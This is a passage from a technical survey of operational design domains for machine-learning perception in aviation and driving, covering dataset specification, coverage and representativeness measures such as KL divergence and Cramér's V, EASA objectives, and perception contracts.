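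This restatement loses information in two places. Belcaid and colleagues suggest keeping the list manageable by folding attributes such as the presence of clouds into a single lighting attribute. A dataset can then satisfy that attribute with sunny images alone. The permitted hours also conflict with the permitted light, since one of their scenarios takes place in a European winter, when it is dark well before 10 pm. Someone has to decide whether dark evenings are inside the ODD, because that determines whether anyone collects images of them.

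### Categories of data

*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) gives the model its own ODD, separate from that of the constituent, which also includes the processing before and after the model. The model's ODD may be identical to the constituent's or smaller. Either ODD can be narrower than the operational domain of the whole system, to keep the design feasible, or wider, to make it more robust.

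Their example is a machine-learning function for take-off. The constituent's ODD covers speeds from Mach 0 to 0.4 and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. The engineers have too little take-off data from below sea level, so they limit the model to altitudes at or above sea level. This limit records the gap in the data, and the constituent has to handle lower altitudes another way.

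Kaakai and colleagues also sort data by where it lies relative to an ODD. The runway examples in this table are invented.

| Category | Meaning | Runway example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Correct data from the interior of the ODD | 1.5 nautical miles out, on the centreline |
| Edge case | Exactly one parameter at its limit | 3 nautical miles out, all else mid-range |
| Feasible corner case | At a corner of the ODD and inside it | 3 nautical miles out and 4° to one side, runway fully visible |
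| Infeasible corner case | At a corner of the ranges but outside the ODD | Extreme position and attitude that push part of the runway out of the image |
| Outlier | Outside the ODD | 4 nautical miles out |
| Inlier | An error that puts a data point inside the ODD | A distance of 2.5 km recorded as 2.5 nautical miles |
| Novelty | Inside the ODD only because the ODD lacks a parameter | Glare from a runway still wet after rain |

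Inliers and novelties are the most troublesome because both pass any check that uses only the ODD's own parameters. Correcting the record fixes an inlier, but a novelty requires revising the ODD and then reconsidering all the data collected under the old version.

The same operating point can fall into different categories for the model and the constituent. Mach 0.1 at sea level is an edge case for the take-off model but nominal for the constituent. Mach 0.4 at 1,300 feet below sea level is an outlier for the model but a feasible corner case for the constituent. An engineer who reads only the constituent's ODD would expect a normal output at the second point, although nobody designed the model to give one.

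Kaakai and colleagues define a corner case as having at least one parameter at its limit, which would include every edge case, but they also describe the two categories as disjoint and place their corner cases where two limits meet. Belcaid and colleagues use "edge case" for something different, such as a drone painted green that flies in front of grass. A company that orders "edge cases" from a data supplier should therefore say which kind it means.

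### Specifying the dataset

*Dataset Definition Standard (DDS)* (Cappi, Chapdelaine et al., 2020) recommends that developers identify the variables of the ODD, write the dataset specification before collecting data, and check the data against it afterwards. The training and test sets should be traceable to the ODD. *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities* (Mattioli, Delaborde et al., 2022) describes this link through descriptive attributes that developers attach to every data sample, derive from the ODD where they can, and treat as the dimensions to sample.

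An ODD mostly lists permitted values, so the dataset specification has to add quantities. Cappi and colleagues want test data to contain each condition in the proportion expected in operation, because otherwise the test result will not match operational performance. They allow training data to include more difficult or critical situations, such as take-off and landing. One ODD therefore leads to at least two specifications with different proportions, and the team has to get the expected proportions from a source other than the ODD.

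The specification also has to define which combinations to include. If a team divides each of the six quantities in the approach cone into ten intervals, it gets a million combinations, and LARD's 12,212 training images could fill at most 1.2 per cent of them. With three intervals each, there are only 729 combinations, but distances of 0.08 and 1 nautical mile fall in the same interval. The runway is more than twelve times wider in the image at the shorter distance.

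The number of images can also overstate coverage. Dario and colleagues took LARD training images inside the approach cone and used 6,410 images of 22 runways for training and 1,458 images of 5 other runways for validation. They kept each runway's images together because images of one runway are so similar that a random split would leak information from one set to the other. Together, the two sets hold 7,868 images but show only 27 runways. A specification that required only a number of images could be met with images of a single runway.

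Even the notation can cause losses. The model-level ODD of Belcaid and colleagues requires 95 per cent of drones to be between 20 and 100 square pixels. In their dataset check, they report that almost 95 per cent of the boxes are smaller than 100 by 100 pixels, or 10,000 square pixels. They may have meant side length in both places, but read literally, the upper limit in the check is a hundred times larger than the one in the requirement.

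*Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs*, by Rabe, proposes a more formal process. A developer first describes the ODD in ordinary language, splits the description into dimensions such as road type and weather, and writes it formally as a set of scenarios. The developer then analyzes an existing dataset along those dimensions, removes data that the scenarios do not need, and adds data for scenarios with too few examples. Each scenario is linked to the images that show it, so someone can trace a scenario to its evidence or an image to the reason for its inclusion.

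Rabe claims in the abstract that this allows much smaller datasets with no loss of performance. However, the paper is a plan for a doctoral thesis, and it lists the experiments on public driving datasets among the next steps. Those experiments are needed to test the claim, because removing images from outside the ODD could also remove examples that make a model more robust.

### Collecting the data

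Some conditions that are easy to specify are hard to find on the road. *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues, 2023) reports on seven group interviews with 19 practitioners from five companies, held between December 2021 and April 2022. One practitioner gave animals as an example of data that an ODD requires but that is not easy to collect. Engineers have to search recordings for the few frames that contain an animal, then send those frames for labelling.

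Another interviewee asked how anyone would define coverage for children. A team could divide the images by the size of the child in the picture or by the surroundings, but would still have to decide whether the children themselves varied enough. An interviewee also described requirements being lost before they reach the data. An engineer can estimate how accurate a function must be, but has to hand that figure to developers, who then decide how accurate the data must be.

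These remarks come from individuals recruited through open calls to the Swedish car industry and the researchers' own contacts, so they cannot show how common the problems are. They do fit the findings of *Towards Safer Cities* (Kroth, Martinez and Peters, 2026) on which conditions a team can plan for. Roads, junctions and buildings are easy to plan for because they are on maps. A team can only partly plan for weather and cannot plan for the presence of particular road users. Road works are hard to plan for because no comparable database lists them.

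Kroth and colleagues also compared public datasets with the area where they wanted to record, in and around the city of Darmstadt. They used map data to look up the roads along each dataset's recorded routes. Roundabouts are difficult for trucks, and they found 33 that trucks can use within 10 kilometres of Darmstadt's centre. nuScenes, a widely used dataset recorded from cars in Boston and Singapore, contains four roundabouts. TruckScenes, recorded from a truck in Germany, contains ten. An ODD entry that reads "roundabouts: permitted" would be true of a truck trained on any of these. The counts show only that a type of junction is scarce, though, since a model may learn more from ten well-chosen roundabouts than from 33 similar ones.

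Collection can also skew the data for a condition that has many examples. In the drone dataset of Belcaid and colleagues, 70 per cent of the objects were in a narrow area at the centre of the image, although the ODD required them to be spread evenly. A model trained on these images might learn to detect drones mainly near the centre and miss one entering from the side.

Belcaid and colleagues corrected the uneven drone positions by surrounding each image with copies of background and cutting out a window at random around the drone. The new dataset is more than three times as large, and its drones are spread evenly. This meets the requirement on position, but a drone moved to the edge of an image still appears as it was filmed at the centre, from the same angle and in the same light. A real drone entering from the side may look different. They chose image processing partly because real flights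 are expensive and the images from one flight depend on each other.

### Labelling images with the conditions they show

A pedestrian detector needs training data with labels that mark the pedestrians. To compare that data with the ODD, a team also needs labels for conditions such as rain, road type and time of day. These are easy to leave out because developers can train the detector without them.

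Each image in LARD is labelled with the airport, the runway, the aircraft's position and attitude, and an estimated time of day, but not the weather or lighting. Dario and colleagues could therefore check the training images only against the approach cone, and 7,868 of the 12,212 images, or 64 per cent, were inside it. They report this as the share inside the ODD, and add in a footnote that they treated the cone as the whole ODD. Since the other clauses can only exclude more images, 64 per cent is an upper limit on the share that satisfies all four.

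The result is surprising because Dario and colleagues' ODD follows the one specified in the 2024 paper on vision-based landing, and they report that this paper had verified that LARD was relevant to and representative of that ODD. They take the low figure as a sign of how difficult it is to work with a single definition of an ODD. The figure does not mean that 36 per cent of LARD is bad data, because whoever generated an image from 4 nautical miles may have had a different use in mind.

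Teams can sometimes add missing conditions afterwards. Kroth and colleagues suggest taking road features from OpenStreetMap, a map maintained by volunteers, and past weather from an online service. They warn that the map may be out of date and that the service estimates past weather with a model, so its records may differ from what the vehicle encountered. A ten-minute shower on one street could easily be missing. Neither source would help with LARD, because a synthetic image has no real weather to look up.

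Object labels can also be less accurate in particular conditions. An interviewee told Habibullah and colleagues that people may be labelled less accurately on a rainy night than by day. Such errors distort test results as well. Suppose 100 pedestrians appear in the rainy test images and the annotators mark only 90 of them. If the model finds 81 of those 90 and none of the other 10, its measured miss rate is 10 per cent but its real miss rate is 19 per cent, because the test doesn't count the 10 pedestrians whom both the annotators and the model missed.

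### Data outside the ODD and holes inside it

The 36 per cent of LARD images outside the cone are data that lie outside the ODD, $O$. A hole is a different fault, in which part of $O$ has no data, so the covered conditions $C$ do not contain all of $O$. A dataset can have either fault or both.

Dario and colleagues fixed the first fault by removing the 4,344 images outside the cone before training their model. This did not fix the second fault, because removing images cannot add data where it is missing. If every remaining image had a roll angle between −2° and 2°, the training set would still be entirely inside the cone, but four-fifths of the permitted roll range would have no data.

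The two faults also cause different problems. Training images from outside the ODD may waste the model's capacity, or they may help it handle conditions near the boundary. They are more harmful in a test set because they change the average score. A detector could look worse if the test includes runways from too far away, or better if the extra images are easy. A hole in coverage leaves the average unchanged, and the planner then relies on perception in conditions that nobody tested.

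### Widening the domain after training

A dataset that covers the ODD can stop covering it if the ODD grows. In the take-off example of Kaakai and colleagues, the specification limits speed to Mach 0.4. Cargo aircraft with a high take-off weight often exceed this, so if an operator uses the function on them, the domain in operation extends to perhaps Mach 0.5. A fifth of the new speed range is then outside the original specification.

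Kaakai and colleagues see two explanations. Either the design was meant to exclude cargo aircraft, or someone discovered a missing requirement in operation. In the second case, the obvious correction is to change the ODD's limit from Mach 0.4 to Mach 0.5, which makes the document match the aircraft's use. But the model's parameters are unchanged and the training and test data still stop at Mach 0.4, so the ODD no longer shows where the evidence ends.

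Widening the ODD is riskier when it adds a condition that combines with all the others. Suppose the developers of the runway detector change a few words in clause 4 to allow dusk. Every combination of distance, angle and runway that the data covered by day now needs data at dusk too, so half of the required combinations have no data.

The data can also become outdated while the ODD stays the same. Cappi and colleagues point out that users have to keep a dataset representative over time, for instance by making sure the sensors in service are identical to those used to collect the data. If an airline replaces a camera with a newer model, every clause of the runway ODD may still be true, even though no training images came from the new camera.

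### Building the ODD from the data

The opposite approach is to derive the ODD from the data. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) treats each recorded combination of conditions as a point in a space with one dimension per parameter. Each point has a kernel, a function that equals 1 at the point and falls towards 0 with distance.

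For a new condition $x$, let $\alpha_i(x)$ be the value of the kernel on recorded point $i$. The method combines the kernels into one score,

$$\alpha(x) = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{N} \bigl(1 - \alpha_i(x)\bigr)$$

and counts $x$ as inside the ODD if $\alpha(x)$ reaches a threshold $\zeta$. If only two points are nearby and their kernels give 0.5 and 0.4, the score is $1 - 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.7$. Several recorded points at a moderate distance can therefore support a condition as strongly as a single close one.

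The algorithm has four main stages:

1. Separate the records into those known to be inside and outside the intended domain, set some of the inside records aside, and merge duplicates among the rest.
2. Place a kernel on each remaining inside record. Points with close neighbours get wide kernels, and isolated points get narrow ones.
3. Compute the score at every outside record. If one is too high, shrink the kernel that contributes most to it, and repeat until all are low enough.
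4. Use the records set aside to choose $\zeta$, so that the ODD wrongly excludes no more than a chosen share of similar future records, for example 10 per cent.

Christensen and colleagues first tested the method on invented domains whose true boundaries they knew. They compared it with the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains all the points. On a curved, banana-shaped domain, the overlap between the derived and true regions was 0.775 for the kernels and 0.338 for the hull, where 1 is a perfect match. The kernels came close to the best established methods for enclosing a set of points on a standard measure of accuracy, but did not beat them. Christensen and colleagues claim that the method's main advantages over these are that it always gives the same result for the same data and provably excludes recorded points that lie outside the domain.

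They then used data from early machine-learning versions of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, with 622,110 recorded points for its vertical part and 385,925 for its horizontal part. The intended ODD was known, so they could compare it with the one derived from the data, using a million test points for each part.

| Result at the 10 per cent setting | Vertical | Horizontal |
|---|---|---|
| Points inside the derived ODD that were truly inside | Over 99% | Over 99% |
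| Points truly inside that the derived ODD included | 59% | 46% |

The derived ODD almost never included points outside the true domain, but it left out around half of the test points inside it. Christensen and colleagues explain that large parts of the known ODD contain no recorded states. Half of the test points were drawn close to recorded states, so the derived ODD probably left out an even larger share of the whole domain.

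A further test on the vertical part used a domain with one region removed. The convex hull wrongly included 55 per cent of held-out points from that region. The kernels included 4 per cent, and about 0.5 per cent when the algorithm also received the region's records as examples of what to exclude.

The main objection is that the method closes the gap between the ODD and the data by shrinking the ODD to what someone recorded. A shuttle team that records only in summer would get an ODD without snow, even if the town has snow in January. The method makes $O$ roughly equal to $C$, so $C$ covers $O$ almost by construction. But the planner needs $O$ to lie inside $F$, the conditions in which perception is good enough, and the method never measures perception's performance. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that unsafe conditions in the records stay in the ODD, that valid conditions absent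 from the records drop out, and that safety within the ODD has to be established separately.

A narrow ODD is still better for the planner than a broad one with evidence for only half of it, provided the operator accepts the narrower service. The method may be most useful alongside an expert-written ODD, which is its intended use. Conditions in the experts' ODD but not in the derived one are candidates for the next recording campaign.

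The method also depends on what the records contain. An ODD derived this way from LARD's metadata could limit distance, angles and time of day, but it could not exclude fog or rain, because no LARD image has a record of the weather.

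## Measuring how much of the domain a dataset covers

Once the images in a dataset have labels for weather, light and other conditions, engineers can compare the dataset with the ODD. Completeness is how fully the data cover the values, and combinations of values, that the ODD allows. Representativeness is how closely the proportions of those values and combinations match the ones expected or prescribed for the ODD.

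A dataset can be complete without being representative, and the reverse. Suppose a shuttle team stages one scene for every permitted combination of weather, light and junction type. The dataset is complete for those three attributes, but a fifth of its scenes may show fog, which the shuttle meets on only three days a year. Another team takes 1,000 images at random moments during a year of service. These images are representative, but there is a 90 per cent chance that none of them shows a condition that occurs at one moment in 10,000.

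### Counting combinations

If an ODD has $n$ attributes with $v$ values each, it has $v^n$ full combinations. The number of combinations of values for any $t$ of the attributes is

$$\binom{n}{t} v^t$$

Ten attributes with four values each give 1,048,576 full combinations but only $45 \times 16 = 720$ pairs of values, such as heavy rain with dusk.

Pairwise coverage is the share of these pairs that appear in at least one image. Each image contains 45 pairs, so about 30 well-chosen images can contain all 720. If a detector fails whenever the road is wet and the sun is low, whatever the other eight attributes are, the set will include at least one image on which it fails.

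A dataset that covers every pair of conditions can still miss combinations of three. Suppose a dataset has one image of an empty street on a rainy night, one of a pedestrian on a dry night, and one of a pedestrian in the rain by day. It contains every pair of rain, night and pedestrian, but no pedestrian on a rainy night. The ten attributes have 7,680 triples, and 30 images can contain at most 3,600 of them. The AMLAS example of high beam, fog, rain, ice and an oncoming vehicle on the wrong side combines five conditions, so a dataset could reach full pairwise coverage without including it.

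Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018), in *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*, generalise this to any number of conditions $k$ and add weights. Experts give each value a whole-number weight, and the number of images a combination needs is the product of its values' weights. If night and rain each have a weight of 3, the dataset needs nine images of rainy nights, and any beyond nine don't count towards coverage. Projection coverage is the number of required images the dataset has divided by the number it needs, with both numbers summed over every choice of $k$ conditions.

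The result depends heavily on $k$. One of their examples has six data points and three conditions with three values each, with a weight of 2 throughout. Coverage is 15 out of 18, or 83 per cent, for single conditions and 17 per cent for pairs. By the same formula, it is under 3 per cent for triples, which here combine all the conditions. A coverage figure is therefore hard to interpret unless the team also states $k$.

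For a fixed $k$, the number of images needed grows polynomially instead of exponentially with the number of conditions. With 20 conditions of three values each, there are about 3.5 billion full combinations but 1,710 pairs. (Cheng and colleagues give 10,260 triples, but their formula gives 30,780.) The main weakness is that the weights are experts' judgments of importance, which the method doesn't check. It also relies on experts to propose largely independent conditions, although they can add rules that exclude impossible combinations.

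### Measuring coverage geometrically

Counting requires dividing continuous quantities such as distance into intervals. Geometric measures avoid this by treating each data point as a position in a space with one dimension per parameter. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2024 paper by Hirschle and others that compared several of these measures.

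- The convex hull gives a clear boundary around the data but takes no account of how densely they fill it, and computing it becomes impractical with many parameters. The approach cone for the runway detector has six ranges and so 64 corners. Sixty-four images, one from each corner, would give a hull that covers all six ranges, with no image from anywhere near the middle.
- The hypersphere measure puts a ball of fixed radius around each data point and adds up the space the balls cover. The result depends strongly on the radius, since in six dimensions doubling it makes each ball 64 times larger. Coverage can even exceed 100 per cent, for instance when balls extend beyond the edge of the domain.
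- Kernel density estimation replaces the balls with smooth bumps and estimates how dense the data are at every point. Hirschle and others favour it because it copes better with many parameters and shows where the data are thin. But someone still has to choose the width of the bumps. Wide bumps hide real holes, and narrow ones create holes between neighbouring points.

All of these measure where the data lie, so a dataset can score well on any of them while its proportions are badly wrong.

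### How little 1.97 million rows can cover

Stefani and colleagues instead divide every parameter into bins and count the combinations across all parameters. Their example is VerticalCAS, an experimental neural network that advises a pilot to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Its inputs are numbers rather than images, so the combinations in its ODD are unusually easy to count. The five parameters are the relative altitude (100 bins), the vertical rate of each aircraft (32 bins each), the time until the aircraft are closest (60 bins), and the previous advisory (9 bins). Together they give 55,296,000 combinations.

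Putting the other aircraft's vertical rate and the previous advisory into a single bin each reduces this to 192,000. Stefani and colleagues then remove encounters that cannot end in a near collision, which they define as a vertical separation below 100 feet. The aircraft can close the gap by at most 3,200 feet a minute, so with $\tau$ seconds left, only altitude differences up to

$$h_{\max}(\tau) = \min\left(1500,\ 100 + \tfrac{3200}{60}\,\tau\right) \text{ feet}$$

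need testing. At 10 seconds the limit is about 633 feet. They also remove encounters in which the aircraft are moving apart vertically, which leaves 76,416 combinations.

The data, 1.97 million rows from earlier simulations, filled 6,455 of the 192,000 combinations (3.36 per cent) and 2,001 of the 76,416 (2.62 per cent). These low figures are expected, because nobody had designed the simulations to cover the ODD. The list of empty combinations is more useful, because a team can turn it into new scenarios.

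Stefani and colleagues describe the reduction as conservative, but parts of it are questionable. The previous advisory is one of the network's inputs, yet an encounter tested with one previous advisory counts as tested with all nine. The method also would not require a test of an aircraft that is below another and descending away from it, although a faulty network could tell that aircraft to climb.

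### Comparing the data with a target distribution

In August 2026 the same group published a complementary method. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen et al., 2026) compares simulation data, again 1.97 million rows, with a target distribution for each parameter. It covers the vertical system and its horizontal counterpart, which advises on turns. The ODD for the vertical system allows altitude differences of up to 2,800 feet, compared with 1,500 in the completeness study, and times of up to 40 seconds, compared with 60, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

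The method takes the target from the best source available, in this order:

1. representative real-world data;
2. representative simulations;
3. a statistical assumption with a physical reason behind it;
4. expert knowledge or existing standards.

If none of these exists, the team marks the parameter as undefined. For the demonstration, Stefani and colleagues relied on expert knowledge and engineering assumptions. They chose a uniform distribution for the time to closest approach, because that time counts down steadily while the simulator records at a fixed rate, and a normal distribution for the aircraft's own vertical rate, because extreme climbs and descents are rare.

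They then divide each parameter's range into $k$ bins. Let $P_i$ be the target share of bin $i$, $Q_i$ its share of the data, and $n$ the number of rows. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is

$$D = \sum_{i=1}^{k} P_i \log\frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

It is 0 when the two distributions match, and it grows quickly where the data fall far short of the target. An empty bin would make it infinite, so Stefani and colleagues give each empty bin a floor value of $10^{-6}$ and rescale the rest.

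The chi-squared statistic compares the number of rows in each bin with the number expected. In terms of shares, it is

$$\chi^2 = n \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{(Q_i - P_i)^2}{P_i}$$

Because $\chi^2$ is multiplied by $n$, the chi-squared test rejects nearly any large dataset. Suppose the other aircraft should be above in exactly half of the rows and is above in 50.2 per cent of them. With 10,000 rows, $\chi^2$ is 0.16, well below the usual limit of 3.84 for two bins. With 1.97 million rows and the same percentages, it is 31.5, and the data fail. The test checks for any departure from the target distribution, and with enough rows it detects differences too small to matter. It also assumes independent rows, although consecutive rows from one simulated flight are nearly identical. In the study, even the time to closest approach failed at every number of bins, although its distribution was almost perfectly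 uniform.

Cramér's V removes the factor $n$:

$$V = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{n}}$$

In the 50.2 per cent example, $V$ is 0.004 for both datasets. Stefani and colleagues rate a $V$ below 0.1 as "Excellent" and one of 0.4 or more as "Fail". The corresponding limits for the divergence are 0.05 and 0.5. These are rules of thumb, since EASA sets no limits for either measure.

| Parameter | Target | Range spanned | Bins filled | Divergence | Cramér's V |
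|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical: relative altitude | Normal | 92.96% | 89.65% | 1.0382, Fail | 0.1682, Good |
| Vertical: own vertical rate | Normal | 87.80% | 64.35% | 1.5507, Fail | 0.2357, Moderate |
| Vertical: time to closest approach | Uniform | 374.85% | 100% | 0.0002, Excellent | 0.0013, Excellent |
| Horizontal: distance | Uniform | 173.95% | 100% | 0.0236, Excellent | 0.0212, Excellent |
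| Horizontal: bearing | Uniform | 100% | 99.41% | 1.1164, Fail | 0.2782, Moderate |
| Horizontal: relative heading | Uniform | 100% | 95.29% | 1.1599, Fail | 0.5563, Fail |
| Horizontal: other aircraft's speed | Uniform | 469.36% | 100% | 0.0444, Excellent | 0.0202, Excellent |
| Horizontal: time to closest approach | Uniform | 272.62% | 100% | 0.0019, Excellent | 0.0060, Excellent |

Figures above 100 per cent mean the data extend beyond the ODD, for example because the simulator kept recording after the aircraft had passed each other. The two distribution measures use only the rows inside the ODD.

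### Why the two measures disagree about altitude

The altitude data span almost the whole range and fill about 90% of the bins. However, most rows lie within 500 feet of zero, while the target spreads broadly over 2,800 feet on either side. The dataset is therefore fairly complete for this parameter but clearly unrepresentative of the target. Yet one measure rates it "Fail" and the other "Good".

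Stefani and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the empty bins, which inflate the divergence. The floor value can have this effect. Suppose a target gives 100 bins equal shares, and a dataset leaves ten of them empty and fills the rest evenly. The divergence is 0.83 ("Fail") with a floor of $10^{-6}$ and just under 0.15 ("Good") with a floor of $10^{-3}$. Cramér's V needs no floor and is 0.33 in both cases.

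However, the floor cannot be the main cause for every parameter. The bearing data fill 99.41 per cent of bins, and under a uniform target a single empty bin adds only about 0.09 to the divergence. Without that contribution, the divergence would still be about 1.0. For altitude, most of the empty bins are probably at the ends of the range, where a normal curve has little weight.

The reported values of $V$ are a more likely cause. Cramér's V is very sensitive to data concentrated in a few bins, as the altitude data are. If a single bin should hold 1 per cent of the rows but holds 10 per cent, $V$ is at least 0.9. A value of 0.1682 is therefore hard to reconcile with the formula.

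When two distributions are close, $D$ is roughly $V^2/2$. The horizontal system's distance has a divergence of 0.0236, so its $V$ should be about 0.22, but the reported value is 0.0212. Its time to closest approach should have a $V$ of about 0.06, but the reported value is 0.0060. Both are about ten times too small, as they would be if someone had also divided $\chi^2$ by 99, the number of bins minus one. Stefani and colleagues mention this division in their discussion, but their formula omits it. The other two well-matched parameters fit this explanation less closely. If the explanation is right, the altitude data have a $V$ of about 1.67 by the printed formula and rate "Fail" on both measures.

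The altitude data would have failed their own criterion anyway. Every bin must contain at least one row before the two measures are considered, and only four of the eight parameters meet that requirement.

### What EASA asks for

Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper lists objectives for applicants and, for many of them, the kind of evidence EASA expects to accept. The data objectives require completeness and representativeness without defining how much of either is enough. The entries for DM-08 and LM-16 follow Stefani and colleagues' descriptions.

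| Item | What it asks for | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| DA-04 | Requirements for data quality, including completeness and representativeness | The levels to require |
| DM-07, completeness | A review of the data against the ODD, for example by dividing the input space into boxes and counting the points in each | The size of the boxes and the number of points |
| DM-07, representativeness | Evidence that the data are independent samples from the right distribution | Where the right distribution comes from, and the pass mark |
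| DM-08 | Test data that cover the whole ODD with the "necessary level" of both properties | What level is necessary |
| LM-16 | Pairwise coverage of the ODD parameters | Combinations of three or more |

EASA says that assessing completeness usually takes extensive expert judgement, case by case. It suggests methods such as the chi-squared test for simple parameters like altitude or image brightness. However, it warns that these parameters may not describe images in enough depth, because nobody can codify every possible background. It also tells applicants to set their requirements before choosing a technique, so that they do not pick one that happens to justify the data they have.

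EASA and the aerospace company Collins tried some of this in a joint project, ForMuLA, which reported in 2023. Their example was a model that estimates a component's remaining useful life. According to Stefani and colleagues, the project checked completeness for only two attributes, mission pattern and operating environment, and judged the result by eye. For representativeness, it compared the durations of flight phases with normal distributions, using the chi-squared test and three others. Data that looked like a good match could still fail. The small dataset also left some bins with too few expected entries for the chi-squared test to be reliable, whereas in the collision-avoidance study the test caused trouble because there was too much data.

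When EASA published Issue 02 in 2024, it expected more methods from a research project called MLEAP, whose final report it has since published. In November 2025, EASA opened consultation on NPA 2025-07, a proposal that contains detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness. A second proposal, planned for 2026, is to apply them to particular areas of aviation, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. In August 2026, Stefani and colleagues were still mapping their method to Issue 02.

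### Where the right distribution comes from

A representativeness score is only as good as the target distribution the data are compared with. Stefani and colleagues accept that the altitude data failed partly because they had assumed a broad normal distribution, although realistic encounters cluster near small altitude differences. A "Fail" may therefore mean that either the data or the experts' assumed distribution is wrong.

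Their method also checks one parameter at a time. A shuttle dataset could have the right share of rain and the right share of night but no rainy nights. They leave such gaps to the separate completeness check, which would detect that rainy nights are missing but not that they are too rare.

In the technical report *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (September 2026), Wiesbrock proposes including probabilities in the ODD itself. The method starts with an ontology, a structured description of the things that can occur in the domain and their properties. The ontology divides the domain into classes, such as "black dog" in a system that tells dogs from cats, and the engineer adds the probability of each class.

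There are too many combinations to write down a probability for each, so Wiesbrock asks only for the distribution of each property and a simple description of how one depends on another, such as summer being warmer than winter. An algorithm then finds a joint distribution that fits. A team can draw test cases from this distribution, and rainy nights will appear in proportion to their probability in the model.

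Wiesbrock uses the example of a classifier that is right for 95 per cent of cats and 85 per cent of dogs to show why the proportions in a test set matter. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures 94 per cent accuracy, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86 per cent. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the classifier's accuracy there is 90.7 per cent. Either tester could have calculated this by weighting their existing results for cats and dogs in that ratio.

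The model also allows a calculation of how many tests are enough. If the requirement is a failure rate of at most $p_0$ and the true rate is $p$, the number $n$ of random test cases should satisfy

$$n \ge \left(\frac{a\,s(p) + b\,s(p_0)}{p_0 - p}\right)^2, \qquad s(x) = \sqrt{x(1-x)}$$

Here $s(x)$ is the standard deviation of a single pass-or-fail test with failure rate $x$. The constants $a$ and $b$ come from the normal distribution, where $a$ depends on the accepted risk of rejecting a good system and $b$ on the accepted risk of accepting a bad one. For risks of 5 and 10 per cent, they are about 1.64 and 1.28. If the true failure rate is half the limit, a team then needs about 2,400 cases for a limit of 1 in 100 and about 24 million for a limit of 1 in a million.

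This is better than making a separate assumption for each parameter because it includes the dependencies between parameters and puts all the assumptions in one model, which a customer or auditor can check against real statistics. But the model still needs numbers, and some of them aren't available. Official statistics may give the ratio of dogs to cats, but nobody counts the pedestrians who wave traffic through a red light.

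Wiesbrock argues that any approximation of the real distribution is better than none, and cites earlier experiments in which even rough models did better than combinatorial testing. But his own example shows that a poor approximation can be worse than none. A tester who had no idea of the ratio and used equal numbers of cats and dogs would measure 90 per cent, which is less than one point out, while one who confidently assumed nine dogs to every cat would be almost five points out. Where the target distribution rests on opinion, a team would do better to calculate the result for several plausible distributions and report the range.

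### Rare conditions

Even a dataset drawn from a perfect target distribution can contain too little data on dangerous conditions, because many of them are rare. Suppose wet roads with low sun make up 0.1 per cent of a shuttle's driving. A representative test set of 10,000 images then has about ten images of that condition. If perception finds the pedestrian in all ten, the true miss rate in that condition could still be as high as 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. To show that the rate is below 1 per cent, the team needs 299 such images without a miss, which would take a representative set of about 299,000 images.

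The team must therefore divide one budget between the two objectives. Collecting extra images of low sun improves the evidence where it is weakest but lowers the dataset's score for representativeness. Weighting resolves most of this conflict. The team can collect 299 images of low sun, report their miss rate separately, and give them a weight of 0.1 per cent in the overall average. Wiesbrock allows this kind of reweighting but points out that it changes the statistical significance of the result, which the team must then recalculate.

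He also describes how to test a single condition. The team fixes that condition and draws everything else from the model's distribution for cases where the condition holds. His example is a requirement to detect people on railway tracks equally reliably whatever their skin colour. An average over everyone could hide a failure to meet it. The same procedure would work for low sun, with traffic, speeds and road types drawn in the mix that occurs when the sun is low.

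### Why a full set of bins does not prove performance

Full coverage would show that the data reach the whole ODD, but not that perception is good enough throughout it, because the coverage measures described here don't use the model's output. A team could calculate them before training a model.

Stefani and colleagues make a similar point with an idea from software testing. To reveal a fault, a test has to run the faulty code, the fault has to disturb the program's state, and the disturbance has to reach the output. Filling a bin meets only the first condition. They add that their bins divide the ODD's parameters, not the network's internal representation of its inputs, where very different encounters may be close together and similar ones far apart.

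One result can stand for a whole bin only if the model performs about equally well throughout it. Wiesbrock's rule is that engineers should keep dividing bins until the failure rate is likely to be the same for all samples within each one. He concedes that this can hardly be done systematically. It is especially difficult for images, because glare, dirt on the lens and the colour of a coat can all vary within one bin.

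Even in a uniform bin, one image is very weak evidence. If perception misses 40 per cent of pedestrians in some condition, it will still pass a single test there 60 per cent of the time. By the calculation used for low sun, one correct detection is compatible with a miss rate of up to 95 per cent.

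## Writing down what perception promises and the planner needs

Coverage measures don't account for the model's output, and ordinary test reports omit what the planner does with it. A perception contract connects the output to the planner's behavior by setting an explicit bound on how far perception's output may differ from the truth, chosen so that the vehicle stays safe whenever the bound holds. Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues introduced the idea in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (2023) and tested it on an electric vehicle's lane tracker and a farm robot that follows crop rows.

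### A bound for every true state

Let $s$ be the true state of the vehicle, such as its position in the lane, and let $p(s, c)$ be what perception reports in that state under conditions $c$. A perception contract is a map $M$ from each true state to the set of reports perception may produce. It is valid for a stated set of environments $E$ and must meet two conditions.

The first is correctness. Let $S$ be a set of safe states, and let $f(s, y)$ be the state that follows when the planner and control act on a report $y$. The vehicle must stay in $S$ whichever of the allowed reports it receives:

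$$f(s, y) \in S \quad \text{for every } s \in S \text{ and } y \in M(s)$$

The second is conformance. The real perception module must produce only reports that $M$ allows:

$$p(s, c) \in M(s) \quad \text{for every } s \in S \text{ and } c \in E$$

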